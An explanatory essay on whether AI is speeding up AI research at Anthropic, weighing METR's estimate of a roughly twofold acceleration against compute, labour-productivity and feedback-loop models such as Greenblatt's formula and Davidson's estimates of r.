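METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week review from mid-August to late October. METR's researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

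The result depends on how we analyse the benchmarks and which models we include. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are added to the data. Anthropic itself had published a lower figure with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

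| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR's range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's earlier figure | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× to 3× plausible) |

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but the case against it then depends heavily on a few very recent data points.

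METR's researchers had not expected such a large acceleration. AI improvements tend to get harder to find and depend on growing compute, so they thought a clear speed-up would need a remarkable increase in some other input. They still disagreed after seeing the evidence, although most of those on the project settled on a doubling.

They gave several reasons why they might be overstating the acceleration. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Earlier in 2026, METR had found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. A gap like this affects the measured acceleration only if it is widening, because if half the passing work was always unusable, usable work has sped up just as much.

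Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. A company that falls behind and then catches up will accelerate even if the rest of the industry doesn't. That could help explain why the figure is lower when other companies' models are included. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

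Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. He said in a public statement quoted by NDTV that revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. METR added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

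### An earlier doubling in public data

AI progress had nearly doubled in speed once before, in 2024, when AI was contributing far less to research. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the public evidence for that acceleration. Its researchers compared eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, on each of four measures of capability. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This penalises a curve that matches the past only because it is flexible.

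On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. One of the three measures was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the straight line for reasoning models there means exponential growth at a faster rate. The hyperbola did not predict best, but several accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not identify a precise pattern of growth.

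The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on this kind of work. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change would have been hard to detect.

The 2024 acceleration shows that a new training method can raise the rate of progress for a long time without a feedback loop. But it doesn't explain METR's result, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes most of the faster period, so Anthropic's doubling was in addition to the 2024 acceleration.

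### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for the jump in scores that came with Claude Mythos. One of the main ones is that Anthropic had trained a model about five times larger than the last, which would bring future progress forward without changing the long-run trend. Another is that AI agents were learning general skills that would continue to bring gains. Todd thought a feedback loop in research was less likely than the larger model. METR's finding about compute is evidence against a larger model explaining the whole year, although the larger model may have contributed to the Mythos jump.

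The direct evidence about AI's contribution is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff answered quickly and because one person's productivity differs from a company's.

METR's own experiments are a reason for caution. In early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably making developers faster, but could no longer measure by how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

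The amount of code has risen much more clearly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic produced eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2021 to 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

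Anthropic had also suggested a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this claim, taken literally, means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

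Even a large gain for researchers produces a smaller gain in progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the formula

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute held fixed, it gives these results.

| Gain in researchers' output | Gain in the speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× |
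| 3.5× | 2× |
| 4× | 2.1× |
| 12× | 3.9× |

So researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of software progress. Doubling overall progress is harder still, because some of it comes from larger training runs. In Ho and colleagues' industry figures, better algorithms and data account for 0.30 of the 0.55 points that the best models gain each year. If the other gains continued at the same pace, algorithms and data would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, that requires almost six times the research labour. Either AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive than many outsiders thought possible, or something else contributed to the speedup.

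One candidate is research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more compute because they have more ideas to test. He calculates that accounting for this extra compute would reduce AI's direct share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

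METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut this argument, because Tadepalli's concern is the compute used to run experiments. But he infers the extra compute largely from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's figures aren't public. If he is right, AI is still partly responsible, since it made the extra compute worth buying. The loop would then depend on the company's budget as well as its software, so it couldn't speed up as freely as one that needed only better algorithms.

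### Can AI choose what to study?

So far, AI has contributed to its own development mostly as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. Recursive self-improvement has therefore not begun by Favaro and Clark's strict definition, but it is well under way by Ord's broad one.

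AI assistance can still speed up research enough to matter for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and that the public version of the risk report had understated the acceleration.

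OpenAI's figures also show that much of the work still needs people. In October 2026, its agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, despite rapid improvement since March.

Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers often call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks. AI models and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

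Results were less encouraging in two "shadow evaluations", in which AI systems attempted the research questions of two papers that had not yet been published, so they could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the attempts and rejected them.

These results can both be right. In *TasteVal*, someone had already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer, so the models only had to find an efficient way to reach it. In the shadow evaluations, the authors judged whether a complete piece of research was good enough. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer the approach they took. Still, the difference fits METR's and OpenAI's finding that AI does best on well-specified tasks. If people have to choose the problems and check the finished work, those steps will increasingly limit the loop as everything between them gets faster.

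### Is r above 1?

If AI eventually does all the research on a fixed set of computers, progress will accelerate only if *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson concluded in March 2025 that it probably does. The best data came from image recognition, where Epoch AI had estimated an *r* of about 1.4 for training efficiency.

Image recognition is not the same as AI research, so Davidson adjusted the figure in several steps to reach his own estimate.

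| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as savings in compute | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds | 4 |
| Assume that compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Remove gains that depended on ever-larger computers | 1.7 |
| Allow for discoveries getting harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

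Some data supports the fifth step. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which looked at the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Multiplying 3 by the ratio of these times, 9/16, gives 1.7. Most of the other steps are informed guesses, and three of them change the answer by a factor of 1.4 or more.

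Davidson's range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If probability is spread evenly across that range on a log scale, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is 58%. The estimate therefore leans slightly towards acceleration, but a small change in one adjustment would be enough to reverse that.

The starting data may be worse than this range suggests. Estimates of software progress rest on limited observations, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the estimates' statistical assumptions could change them by nearly a factor of ten. If research effort doubles every year, *r* is 2.6 when software becomes six times as efficient each year, but only 1 when it becomes twice as efficient.

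Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from better data and from a few innovations that save more computing power at larger scales. The savings from these innovations grow as companies build bigger computers, which looks like steady progress in software, but they would stop growing if the computers stopped getting bigger. Davidson's fifth step tries to correct for this, and the correction may need to be larger.

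METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is weak evidence that *r* is high. To estimate *r*, we would need to know how much research effort, including AI's contribution, grew over the same year.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

A high *r* may not be enough if AI researchers run out of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes, but if the mix hardly changed, companies probably need both in fixed proportions.

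When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of about 2.6, which implies that a company could get far more research done by adding AI researchers alone. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would soon have nothing to do without more compute.

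Both estimates come from the same companies over the same years. Total compute grew enormously, but so did the compute needed for a full-scale experiment, so the number of full-scale experiments grew much less. The choice between the estimates depends on whether small experiments predict large ones well enough, which these data can't show. The data also come from a period when staff and compute changed by ordinary amounts, so neither estimate is a safe guide to a company with a thousand times as many AI researchers.

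Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 and a labour weight of 0.55, so *r* would have to exceed 1.8 for growth to accelerate with fixed compute. Davidson's estimate of 1.2 is lower, but he had already reduced it to allow for scarce compute, so the comparison counts part of the effect of scarce compute twice.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. With an *r* of 2 and Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the strength is 1.1, so the loop accelerates. If people still do much of the work, better software raises research effort by less than this weight implies, and the loop can fade even if the research is no harder. Someone can therefore expect high returns to research and still doubt that a runaway process is close.

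Better research taste could strengthen the loop. By Greenblatt's formula, learning 2.3 times as much from each experiment would speed up software progress by about 45%. More importantly, if experiment efficiency kept doubling every three months, as in *TasteVal*, it could continue to offset a shortage of compute. It is unclear how long the doubling could last, since even a perfect researcher needs some experiments.

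### How far is the loop from running away?

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger for the process to run away. If that happens at a feedback strength of 1, the strength was then about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. The performance of OpenAI's agents gives this view some support, because a system that fails most half-day research tasks can't yet replace many researchers.

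METR's study, published two months later, points to a stronger loop. METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, research compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

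Naam's argument could hold even without bottlenecks. A company could keep improving its models for a year without meeting any new obstacle, and its self-improvement loop could still fade whenever people stopped adding staff and compute.

Compute may become a bigger constraint after that year. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their AI compute faster than the world's total supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which they could grow only about as fast as the total supply. Companies were already spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so making the supply grow faster would take dramatic changes in the economy.

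### Why a doubled pace fits both outcomes

Fermi's reactor helps explain what the doubling could mean. A reactor multiplies the neutrons from an outside source even when *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below 1. In AI research, people are the outside source. Suppose people alone would produce one unit of progress per cycle, and each unit improves the AI enough to add *k* more in the next cycle. The table shows total progress per cycle, starting from one unit.

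| Cycles completed | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 11 | 32 |

The speed of progress roughly doubles in all three cases. With *k* at 0.5, it approaches double its starting value over many cycles and levels off. With *k* at 1 or above, it doubles after one cycle and keeps rising. Jones's equation gives the same long-run result for a weak loop, where *k* is below 1. If staff and compute grow steadily, the loop multiplies the growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5.

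METR's central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it made progress about 72% faster. That implies a *k* of 0.42 if the loop has had time to settle, or 0.72 if only one cycle has finished. Naam's range would make progress at most 25% faster in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate but compatible with its lowest plausible speed-up, 1.3. A speed-up of 3, at the top of METR's range, implies a *k* of 0.62 for a settled loop and 1.6 after one cycle, so the range includes both a weak loop and a runaway one.

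The timing of the cycles would help narrow this down, but three unreleased models in four months aren't enough to determine it, because companies can train several models at once and a new model may help with research long after the next one has started training.

*k* can also change. It rises when AI takes over another part of research and falls when problems get harder or experiments become scarce. A loop well below the threshold now could cross it later, and one above it could drop back.

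The speedup from a single improvement in tools would fade. Suppose AI doubled researchers' output once and never got any better at research. With software improving sixfold a year and *r* at 1.2, Jones's equation implies that the speed of software progress would double at first, fall to 1.3 times its old level after six months, and be only 13% above it after a year, because researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner. If *r* were 3.6, progress would still be 44% faster after a year. For the pace to stay doubled, there would have to be repeated gains from AI or gains from another source, such as a new training method like those that sped up progress in 2024.

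More measurements could distinguish these cases. If Anthropic's progress is still about twice as fast as before after several more generations of models, *k* is probably below 1. If the pace has doubled again without much faster growth in staff or compute, it will be much harder to argue that the loop is weak.
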